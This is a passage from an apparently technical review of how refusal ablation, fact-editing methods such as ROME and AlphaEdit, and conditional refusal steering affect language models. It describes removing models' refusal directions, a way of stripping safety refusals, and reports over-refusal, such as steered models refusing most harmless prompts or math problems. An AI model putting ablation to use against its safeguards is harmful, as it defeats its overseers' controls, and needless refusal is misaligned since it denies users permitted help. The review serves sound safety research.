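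Ablation also lowered most test scores for models that reason at length before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four of these models on competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond and a mixed set of difficult reasoning problems. Ten of the twelve scores fell after ablation, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more would fall about 2% of the time, although scores from the same model are not fully independent.

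Long reasoning may partly explain a model's fragility, because an early error can spoil the later steps. But the military model is built on gpt-oss-20b, one of the four models in which Yamaguchi and colleagues studied refusal, and its GSM8K score held up. The difficulty of the test could matter more. A capable model may still solve grade-school arithmetic after a small disturbance that would cause errors in graduate-level science.

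The choice of direction also affected whether the model finished its reasoning. Before ablation, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish in 2% of attempts on a set of harmful requests. After ablating a direction taken from activations at the end of the prompt, the rate was 40%, and some of the unfinished reasoning repeated itself endlessly or turned into gibberish. With a direction taken from the reasoning, the rate was 4%.

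### Stock forecasts with nothing to refuse

Capability tests measure accuracy, so they cannot detect a change in a model's inclinations that doesn't affect accuracy. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, measured such a change with stock forecasts. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for refusal ablation, usually when it is permanent.) Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. Fafuła chose this task because the weekly direction of a stock is almost impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two models was unlikely to reflect skill.

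The study compared the original Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with ablated versions of each, both of which came from the same publisher. Each model made five forecasts for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, or 5,400 forecasts per model and 21,600 in total. Every model received the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate for and against the stock. Because the two original models completed all 10,800 of their forecasts without refusing, any difference between an original and its modified version is a side effect.

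Besides the forecast, each model had to state its confidence, choose a time horizon and write a "confession", a sentence admitting a weakness in its decision. The table shows how the ablated models differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that were "up" | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
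| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words of confession | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Share of forecasts with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |
| Answers in a valid format | 100% before and after | 100% before and after |

Both ablated models were more optimistic than the originals. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The market's 15.4% rise over the period cannot explain the gap, because both versions of each model were given the same evidence. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

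Stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. All four models were still about equally consistent across the five repeated answers, so a user who took Gemma's lower stated confidence as a sign of indecision would have been misled.

The extra optimism did not improve the forecasts. Ablated Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, which is the expected result of predicting "up" more often.

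A general loss of ability does not explain the results either. All four models gave every answer in the required format. On the other checks of instruction following, Qwen scored the same before and after ablation, although its confidence and time horizon changed a great deal. Gemma, however, became slightly less precise. The share of its answers that named a specific price or level at which it would reverse its forecast fell from 95% to 85%.

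Fafuła argues that the modified models were not simply speaking more freely, because the originals had refused nothing and greater freedom should have raised confidence in both families. Another explanation is possible because ablation removes the component along the refusal direction even when that component is too small to cause a refusal. Arditi and colleagues noted that what they called the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger". If a model also uses this direction to assess the risk of a falling share price, removing it could make the assessment more optimistic. Nobody has tested this. Fafuła also suggests that the models may have shifted more broadly toward positivity or agreeableness, which would fit the increase in flattery that Siu and colleagues found after removing refusal.

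### Which predictions came first

Preregistration means recording a prediction before collecting the data, so that a researcher cannot later present a chance result as the expected one. Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and the data confirmed only the first, greater optimism.

The second prediction was that ablation would reduce the share of forecasts with a confidence of 0.45 or less. Almost no forecasts were that low in any model, so the measure was useless. The cutoff of 0.60 was chosen after looking at the data, and at that cutoff the share rose in Gemma, contrary to the prediction.

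The third concerned words of doubt. The plan called for fixing the word list before the run, but Fafuła made the list afterward and so treats the result as exploratory. The conclusion depends on which words are counted. Both ablated models used fewer uncertainty words and more concessions, but the combined total rose for Gemma and fell for Qwen.

### A faulty template, and the limits of published checkpoints

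The first run of the ablated Gemma model had to be discarded because its publisher had included an outdated chat template, the file that determines how a conversation is laid out as text for the model. The template wrapped the instructions in brackets and quotation marks and replaced line breaks with visible code. The original and modified models therefore received different prompts, and any difference between the models could have come from the template.

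Fafuła found the fault by comparing the prompts token by token, then collected all 5,400 forecasts again with the original template. The optimism remained. An earlier pilot used compressed models, but the original and modified versions had been compressed with different software. In that pilot, ablation appeared to remove low-confidence answers. With uncompressed models, Gemma gave more of them after ablation.

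Comparing published checkpoints, the weight files that people download, can show how they behave under the same conditions, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know. It cannot show that removing refusal caused the differences. The publisher's exact procedure is not fully public, so the files may differ in other ways, and the two model families may not have received quite the same treatment. Fafuła attributes the opposite shifts in confidence to differences between the original models, since the publisher was the same, but different settings for each model could also have produced them.

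The comparison also lacks a control that makes an equally large but unrelated change to the same model. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the optimism depends on the refusal direction or would follow from many changes of that size. The study covers only one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role, so it does not show that the modified models are more optimistic in general.

### Beliefs about minds and gods

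In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) ablated refusal themselves in three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, so they knew exactly what had changed. They then gave the models questionnaires designed for people. The models' ratings of their own mental capacities rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings for animals rose from 4.04 to 5.59 and those for technology from 1.88 to 3.66, while ratings for humans did not change significantly. Agreement with belief in God rose slightly, from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6.

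Average MMLU accuracy did not change, and scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs did not fall significantly. A developer who relied only on those tests would have found no side effects.

Kim and colleagues interpret the shift as a return to more humanlike answers that safety training had suppressed. Their survey data support this for many questions about religion and values, but the ratings of minds support it only in part. Human respondents gave animals an average rating of 6.25, and the ablated models came closer to that than the original models did. For technology, chatbots and natural objects such as mountains, the original models' ratings were within 0.2 points of the human average, and ablation raised them well above it.

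The angles between the model's internal directions offer a partial explanation. In Llama 3 8B, chat training had widened the average angle between the safety direction and the direction for attributing minds from 100 to 110 degrees. When an angle exceeds 90 degrees, moving along one direction also means moving backward along the other, and this effect is stronger at 110 degrees than at 100. The angle between the safety direction and the direction for reasoning about other people's beliefs stayed at 86 degrees.

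### An ability that improved

A side effect can also be an improvement. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B can tell that someone has interfered with its activations. The researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread", then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In control trials, they added no vector.

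Ablating refusal raised the rate at which the model detected injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%. The share of trials in which the model both reported an injection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms also rose, from none to 7.3% of control trials.

Detection also improved to some degree in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The best gain after subtracting false alarms ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 points, with the largest in Gemma. However, one of the models had a negligible average gain at one moderate injection strength. Ablating a random direction of the same size usually did not improve detection over the unmodified model. This control links the gain to the refusal direction, a link that the stock forecasts could not establish.

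The proposed explanation is that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that ablation weakens this denial. To test this, the researchers trained unablated models to affirm such states, and their detection also improved. The higher self-ratings that Kim and colleagues measured fit this explanation too.

Ablation may not have made the models more sensitive to the planted concepts. Hits and false alarms both rose, as they would if the evidence inside the model stayed the same but less of it was enough to produce a "yes". The change could still help someone check whether a model has been tampered with, if 7 false alarms in 100 are acceptable. Ablation also made Gemma incoherent at higher injection strengths, so the main comparison used a weaker injection than most of the other experiments.

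### One refusal direction or several

The 2024 paper found that a single direction was enough to control refusal in each of 13 models. It described this result as an existence proof and did not rule out other directions that would also work. Wollschläger and colleagues later found regions of such directions, spanning up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

They also found that removing one of two directions at right angles can weaken the other in later layers, even though geometry predicts no effect at the layer where the change is made. Even when they required that removing either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged, they found several directions that influenced refusal. Removing several of these together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that they act through partly different mechanisms.

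Models also decline for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

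*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) more sharply separates refusals of harmful requests from refusals of questions about the model itself, in Gemma 2 9B. Suppressing features linked to refusals of harmful requests left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing features linked to refusals of questions about the model left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. But much of the apparent drop in refusals of questions about the model was a change of wording, from formal refusals to evasive answers.

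This separation seems to conflict with the questionnaire results, in which ablating the safety direction changed what models, including Gemma 2 9B, reported about themselves. The difference may come from the measurements, since a rating can move two points on a ten-point scale without changing whether the model declines to answer.

There is also good evidence that a single direction can account for most of a model's tendency to refuse. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) disabled a set of internal connections that refusal depended on, then restored one number for each token of the prompt, its position along the refusal direction at one layer. This recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse on 64 harmful prompts. The paper cautions that the result applies to that experiment and does not show that all refusal is one-dimensional.

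The two sets of findings are compatible. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their eleven directions made models refuse more, with a similar increase in needless refusals, and that the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. They attribute this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to one kind. A single direction can control much of the behavior through the shared features without including everything that contributes to it.

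The side effects of a fixed change depend on which direction is removed. Removing either of two directions can reduce refusals, but the resulting models can differ by several points on TruthfulQA or in how often they fail to finish their reasoning. So we can't assume that a good test result for one ablated model holds for another that refuses just as rarely.

Removing more directions could eliminate refusals that removing a single direction misses, but it would also give the change more ways to affect the model's other behavior. If the directions are at right angles, the squared size of the change to an activation is the sum of the activation's squared components along them, so each added direction makes the change larger or leaves it the same size.

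## Side effects of editing facts in a model

People edit a model to change one fact, but an edit is still a fixed intervention, because the new weights process every later input.

The rank-one formula implies that an edit affects other inputs in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. ROME uses a weighted version of this overlap. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, write its change to the weights as

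Δ = (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk],

where k is the key for the edited subject, v is the layer output that leads to the new answer, and C describes how much ordinary text uses each direction. For any other key q, the output shifts by v − Wk multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk].

The fraction s is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to zero for unrelated text, though it is rarely exactly zero. The matrix C⁻¹ protects common inputs by giving less weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

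### The standard scores

Researchers usually give an edit three scores. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, explain them with an edit that changes the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden:

- **Reliability** is whether the model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name.
- **Generalization** is whether it also gives the new name when the question has different wording.
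- **Locality** is whether answers to other questions stay the same, such as who the president of France is.

A few unrelated questions are a weak test of locality. If an edit corrupts a model's answers to 1% of other factual questions, a random sample of 50 has about a 61% chance of missing the damage entirely. Random questions are also unlikely to concern subjects close to the edited one, where Meng and colleagues found that damage tends to occur.

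The scoring can also hide damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 locality questions from zsRE. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the benchmark's. One common score is the share of answer tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. On this score, the model got 40.6% on questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it couldn't. Because the two results are so close, the score would change little if an edit made the model lose a fact.

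Another common test compares the probabilities of only two answers. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's affiliation from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Testers then ask the model where a colleague from Illinois works, and the edit passes if Illinois is still more probable than MIT. The test would record no damage even if the probability of Illinois fell from 60% to 5% and that of MIT rose from 1% to 4%.

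Liu, Xu and colleagues instead recommend directly comparing the original and edited models' predictions, and they use KL divergence as a baseline for such measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses KL divergence and also measures the share of the original model's 1, 5 or 10 most likely tokens that remain among the edited model's most likely ones. Both measures can detect gradual drift, and neither requires the original answer to have been correct.

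### How the usual evaluation inflated success

Tests of whether an edit works have also been too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 2 7B to correct its wrong answers to questions, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

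They traced the gap to four features of the usual evaluation, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. The table shows the effect of removing these features one at a time. FT-M retrains a small part of the model, MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and WISE and GRACE store edits in added modules.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
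| With task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| And the model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| And a judge gives no credit for partial matches | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| And the answer runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

The usual evaluation feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so one mistake cannot lead to another. It also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides what the model would write next. For example, one edited model gave the intended answer, "April 1st", then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

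An edited model may give the correct answer without having learned the fact. If an edit changed what the model knows, a negated question should rarely produce the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* compares cases where the edit and the test question have matching meanings with cases where they have opposite meanings, and concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts. An edit that ties a subject to an answer regardless of the rest of the sentence would probably also disrupt the model's answers to other questions about that subject.

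Benz and colleagues examined one edit to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Before the edit, the model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the leading candidate only around layer 42. After a ROME edit changed the answer to "Germany", the new answer was already the leading candidate at layer 24. The model seems to process the inserted fact differently from one it learned in training, but a single example can't establish how general this is.

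### When one edit breaks a model

Single edits usually have few side effects, and Yang, Sun and colleagues found consistently good locality after them. In rare cases, though, one edit can wreck a model. Earlier research linked such failures in ROME to subjects that consist of a single token and stand at the very start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 XL with three new edits, all deliberately false:

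| Edit | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of Australia | Several tokens, at the start | Perplexity almost unchanged |
| The capital of Germany is Paris | One token, in the middle | Perplexity normal |
| China is located on the continent of Antarctica | One token, at the start | Perplexity 50 times higher |

The cause is a small denominator in ROME's formula. With the same numerator, a denominator of 0.001 instead of 1 makes the weight change a thousand times larger. In the edit about China, both the denominator and the size of the change were about three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges. A change that large overwhelms the original weights, so even a small overlap with the edited key can disrupt other text.

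This failure is avoidable. Later research attributed it to inconsistent keys in ROME's implementation, and Yang, Sun and colleagues used a corrected version called R-ROME. A developer can also check the size of the change before applying it.

Some editing methods damage a model more readily than others. Gu and colleagues found that a single edit with KN, which alters individual neurons associated with a fact, reduced Llama 1 7B's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks they tested. The edit involved less than 1% of the model's weights.

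### Many edits in the 2024 studies

A model that needs one correction will probably need more, so researchers began applying edits one after another. In 2024, Gu and colleagues tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and two 7B Llama models. They measured performance on tasks that included arithmetic, summarization and sentiment analysis, and found that scores fluctuated but generally fell as edits accumulated.

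Gu and colleagues blamed the side effects on excessive changes to the weights and proposed a remedy called RECT. It keeps only the elements of an update that are largest relative to the weights they change, and sets the rest to zero. Keeping the top 40% preserved more than 94% of reliability and generalization and improved scores on most of the other tasks, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. They left open whether RECT would work for larger numbers of edits.

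Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to 1,000 edits and more in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* The table gives MMLU accuracy for Llama 2 7B. PMET is related to MEMIT, and MEND trains a second network to calculate the weight changes.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.7% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
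| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | Not tested | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | Not tested | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

Guessing would give 25%, so a score near zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. After 10,000 edits, models returned empty strings or random characters whatever the input, which Li, Liu and colleagues call the muting effect. PMET's stable results did not carry over to Mistral 7B, where the MMLU score was almost unchanged after 10 edits but fell to zero after 20.

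MEND's stability is also doubtful. Li, Liu and colleagues measured general abilities but not whether the edits lasted. Yang, Sun and colleagues later found that both reliability and locality were zero after 1,000 MEND edits to the chat version of the same model. The two groups used different facts, and the conflict between their results remains unexplained.

An edited model can lose accuracy before its text becomes incoherent. In one GSM8K question, the task is to add up three months of downloads (60, 180 and 126), and the correct total is 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 7B left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 edits, it answered 126, the figure for the last month alone. Both answers were fluent, and the model's average GSM8K score after 50 edits was no lower than before editing.

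Some broken models appeared safer. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, Llama 2 7B scored 42.8% before editing and 56.7% after 50 KN edits, even though its MMLU score had fallen to zero. Broken models repeatedly scored either 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%. This suggests that each model was giving the same answer to every question.

Li, Liu and colleagues also concluded that larger models resist editing damage better, but their evidence is weak. They tested Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After 10 ROME edits, MMLU accuracy was zero for the two smallest models, 25.5% at 1 billion parameters, 22.7% at 2.8 billion, 1.9% at 6.9 billion and 2.6% at 12 billion. None of the unedited models scored above 28%, so MMLU could hardly detect lost knowledge. The MEMIT scores for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are identical to four decimal places on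 every test, which looks like a copying error.

### How small disturbances add up

Suppose that each edit shifts the output for an unrelated input by 0.1 of the distance it moves the output for its own subject. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their squared lengths add up on average. After n edits, the typical total is

0.1 × √n.

After 100 edits the total is 1, so the unrelated input has moved as far as a single edit moves its target. After 1,000 edits the total is about 3.2.

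The total grows faster if the shifts tend to agree. With an average cosine similarity of c between them, it becomes

0.1 × √(n[1 + (n − 1)c]).

If c is only 0.01, 1,000 edits move the input by about 10.5 instead of 3.2. If all the shifts point the same way, they move it by 100.

Measurements by Gu and colleagues suggest that real edits change a model's weights in partly the same direction. They added up the absolute changes to the weights that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, and the total was 9,079 after one edit and 63,248 after fifteen, about seven times as much. If the edits were equally large, the ratio would be about 3.9 for random directions and 15 for identical ones. The later edits may also have been larger, which would raise the ratio too.

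Accumulated edits harm one another as well as the model's original knowledge. When Yang, Sun and colleagues applied five batches of 20 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the first batch initially worked well, but its success fell sharply as they added the other four.

After 1,000 edits made one at a time, reliability under realistic conditions averaged 9.3% across all methods and three models. Most of that average came from FT-M, which scored 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. Locality averaged 21.3%, or about 4% excluding GRACE.

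One partial remedy is to include the keys of earlier edits when calculating a new one, which removes much of the overlap between the edits. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) proved in *BetaEdit* that this makes the total change to the weights smaller, provided the edits do not oppose each other. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the method preserved more of the edits and more of the model's MMLU accuracy.

### Confining edits to unused directions

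Fang and colleagues introduced AlphaEdit in 2025 to prevent the disturbance altogether. The method takes a sample of keys that represent knowledge worth preserving and removes the part of each edit that responds to them. For example, if all the preserved keys lie along (1, 0), AlphaEdit replaces an edit key of (0.6, 0.8) with (0, 0.8). A preserved input such as (5, 0) then has no overlap with the edit.

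In general, AlphaEdit multiplies the update Δ by a projection matrix P. If K₀ contains the preserved keys and PK₀ = 0, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The directions that the preserved keys do not use form their null space. The layer's output for these keys stays exactly the same, no matter how many edits follow.

AlphaEdit's guarantee is only approximate in practice. Liu, Liu and Li note that the preserved keys usually use every direction to some extent, so an exact projection would prevent any edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions whose use falls below a small threshold as unused. As a result, each edit slightly disturbs preserved knowledge. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this disturbance grew and often exceeded MEMIT's.

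The guarantee also depends on which text supplies the preserved keys. *Moir* (2026) compares the usual sample, taken from Wikipedia, with a sample designed for each model. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test, to nearly zero with the Wikipedia sample, but both scores stayed near their original levels with the model-specific sample. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were stable with either sample. Wikipedia contains little worked arithmetic or code, which may explain why it did not protect those abilities in Qwen3.

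Researchers disagree about how many edits AlphaEdit can make before it damages the model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) confirms that it is stable up to 3,000 edits, and reports that performance declines around 5,000 but does not collapse by 10,000. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, found severe damage after 3,000 edits. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact. Capability is the average score on five general benchmarks.

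| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1% |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 60.8% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

Differences in models, datasets and settings could explain the disagreement. The reliability and generalization scores in this table come from the lenient kind of test, which feeds the model the correct tokens.

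UltraEdit preserved almost all of the model's general capability but scored only 6.4% on locality. A developer who ran only general benchmarks would have missed the widespread changes to other facts.

KLOD had the best locality. It retrains part of the model, but stops strengthening a new answer once that answer's probability reaches 85%. It is also designed to keep the relative probabilities of all other tokens the same. Even with KLOD, Llama 3 lost more than half of its locality, and Qwen2.5 7B kept only 29.5%.

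### Merging edits from several organizations

Hospitals or banks might want to combine their corrections in one model without sharing the underlying data. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) showed that an existing way of merging such edits breaks AlphaEdit's guarantee. They divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL equally among ten simulated organizations and merged the results. Compared with making all the edits in one place, this lowered edit success from 97.1% to 79.7% and accuracy on related facts from 64.4% to 60.2%.

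The merging rule multiplies each organization's update by a matrix that reflects how much its edits use each direction. This can turn an update back toward the directions that AlphaEdit excluded. For example, if an update that responds only to (0, 1) becomes one that responds to (0.2, 1), a preserved input of (5, 0) produces a change of 1. About 14% of the merged update, measured by length, lay outside the permitted directions.

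Simple averaging preserves the guarantee because scaling an update does not change its direction. But averaging ten updates divides each one by ten, which could make the edits too weak. Sugawara and Okada instead derived a merging rule that matches AlphaEdit's formula. This rule restored accuracy on related facts and recovered most of the lost edit success. It matches centralized editing exactly only if each organization calculates its update once, from the same state of the model.

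### Which facts suffer most

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that among facts a model already answered correctly, popular facts were more fragile than obscure ones, even though models learn obscure facts less well. They built a network of 432,562 facts in which two facts are neighbors if they share a person, place or other entity. A fact counts as popular if many other facts point to its answer.

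Researchers taught four models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and asked them about facts up to five links away from the false ones. In all four models, answers about popular facts were more likely to change from right to wrong than answers about obscure ones. Updating a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, although this was clear only in Qwen3.5 9B.

Similar names explain few of these errors, because the updated and tested entities had nearly identical names in less than 1% of pairs. In those pairs, 63.5% of answers became wrong, compared with about 35% when the names had little in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the model's internal pathways with other knowledge.

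Preserving the model's original predictions on a small set of popular facts reduced the damage from editing. In Qwen3.5 9B, 68.0% of correct answers became wrong with this protection, compared with 79.8% without it and 74.7% when the preserved facts were chosen at random. Much of the damage reached facts that were not closely related to the edited one. Without protection, 79.6% of correct answers became wrong among facts two links from the edited one, and 74.6% among facts five links away.

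Zhang and colleagues made their updates with LoRA, a form of retraining that adds small trainable matrices to the weights. Their results may not apply to ROME or AlphaEdit, which calculate the change to the weights directly. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched a name on a list, so some errors may have been changes in wording.

### How the harm differs from steering

A single edit usually does little harm, but the damage grows as later edits overlap with earlier ones. An early test therefore poorly predicts later performance. Llama 2 7B kept almost its original MMLU score after 100 MEMIT edits but scored zero after 500. By contrast, a developer can measure much of a steering vector's harm as soon as the vector is in place.

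Steering is also easier to suspend than a weight edit. A developer can leave the steering vector out for a request that involves arithmetic and restore it for the next, while a weight edit stays in place for both. Removing the edit means reloading the original weights or subtracting a saved copy of the change, and both options affect every input. Subtracting an early edit also doesn't fully undo its influence, because the method calculated later edits from weights that already included it.

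Storing edits outside the original weights avoids some of these problems, but the edits may not take effect. After 1,000 edits, GRACE, which stores edits this way, had perfect locality in all three models that Yang, Sun and colleagues tested, but its reliability was about 2%.

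## Fixed and input-dependent interventions compared

A developer can leave a steering vector out of any request, so software can decide whether to apply it to each one. Researchers can therefore test directly whether uniformity causes the harm by keeping the goal the same and changing only whether the intervention depends on the input. According to the variance argument, one constant shift cannot suit inputs that require different shifts, but the argument does not quantify how much of the measured damage comes from this mismatch.

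### A gate that decides whether to steer

The simplest design is a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write the new activation as

h′ = h + g·αv,

where g is 1 if the prompt meets a condition and 0 if it doesn't. They abbreviate the method to CAST, but it is unrelated to Li and Kasneci's correction of the same name, so it is called conditional steering here. To make a model refuse only harmful requests, it works in four steps:

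1. Collect activations for 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones.
2. Compute a condition vector, the main direction along which the two groups differ.
3. Search for the layer and threshold that best separate the groups. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when an activation's similarity to the condition vector at layer 7 is below 0.048.
4. In use, check each prompt once. If the gate opens, add the refusal vector at every token of the answer.

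Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On average, the unsteered models refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. With the fixed vector, they refused 93% of the harmful prompts and 85% of the harmless ones. With the gate, they refused 84% and 4%, so the gate was somewhat less effective than the fixed vector but avoided almost all of the needless refusals.

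This was an easy test for the gate, because the new prompts resembled the ones used to build it. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) used harder ones. For each of four models, it started with 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another language model then wrote 19 variants of each prompt, plus five harmless prompts with the same structure and five harmless prompts that reused its dangerous words. Each cell of the table shows the figures for the unsteered model, a fixed refusal vector and a gated refusal vector, in that order.

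| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Similar harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.5 / 45.7 / 63.1 | 40.1 / 95.6 / 82.5 | 98.6 / 66.8 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 / 40.4 / 60.8 | 32.2 / 89.9 / 67.5 | 99.2 / 63.2 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 68.3 / 62.1 / 68.2 | 31.2 / 88.4 / 81.5 | 97.1 / 47.8 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 58.4 / 41.2 / 57.9 | 18.2 / 87.1 / 58.5 | 98.8 / 28.4 / 76.8 |

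The gate prevented between 83% and 99% of the MMLU loss, but only 47% to 78% of the loss on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It probably stayed closed for most exam questions because they look little like harmful requests, whereas a harmless question about poisons is harder to distinguish from a harmful one. On Llama, a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen a loss of 0.07 points and missed a 26-point fall in answers to harmless prompts. The gate also kept only 58% to 88% of the fixed vector's improvement in refusing harmful prompts, and some of the reduction in side effects may reflect this weaker effect.

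### What a gate's mistakes cost

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests need steering. A gate triggers for 90% of them and wrongly triggers for 5% of the other 900. It steers 90 + 45 = 135 requests, a third of them needlessly, and misses 10 that need steering. A fixed vector would steer all 1,000, including the 900 that don't need it.

The table shows what happens to the same gate when the inputs change.

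| Situation | Steered correctly | Steered needlessly | Missed | Needless share of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 90 | 45 | 10 | 33% |
| Only 10 requests need steering | 9 | about 50 | 1 | 85% |
| Gate wrongly fires on 20% of the rest | 90 | 180 | 10 | 67% |
| Same, and it catches only 60% | 60 | 180 | 40 | 75% |

In the second row, the gate is as accurate as in the first. Most of the requests it steers do not need steering, but only because fewer requests now do. In the last row, both error rates are higher, as they might be if users disguise harmful requests and ask harmless questions on unfamiliar subjects. Even then, the gate avoids steering 720 of the 900 requests that a fixed vector would steer needlessly, but it fails to steer 40 that need it and that the fixed vector would have steered.

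The results for Hermes 2 Pro allow a rough estimate of a real gate's error rates. The model refused 19.3% of harmful prompts without steering, 98.0% with the fixed vector and 83.3% with the gate. If the gate's opening did not depend on how the unsteered model would have answered, the gate opened for about 81% of these prompts. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives about 1.5%. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, this gate would steer about 81 of the harmful requests and 14 of the harmless ones, and miss about 19 harmful requests.

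Other gates have been much less accurate. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on the activations of Llama 2 7B. It flagged 67% of a set of adversarial requests, but also 20% of the questions in MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation. At those rates, it would steer 247 of the 1,000 requests, 73% of them needlessly. Llama Guard 2, a separate model, flagged 70% of the adversarial requests and none of the MT-Bench questions, but running it roughly doubled the memory required. Some of the adversarial requests were not clearly harmful, so the true detection rates may be higher.

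A gate can also fail completely on a kind of input its developers didn't consider. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that conditional steering can mistake mathematics problems from MATH and GSM8K for harmful requests, so the model refuses them and scores 0%.

### A strength that varies by token

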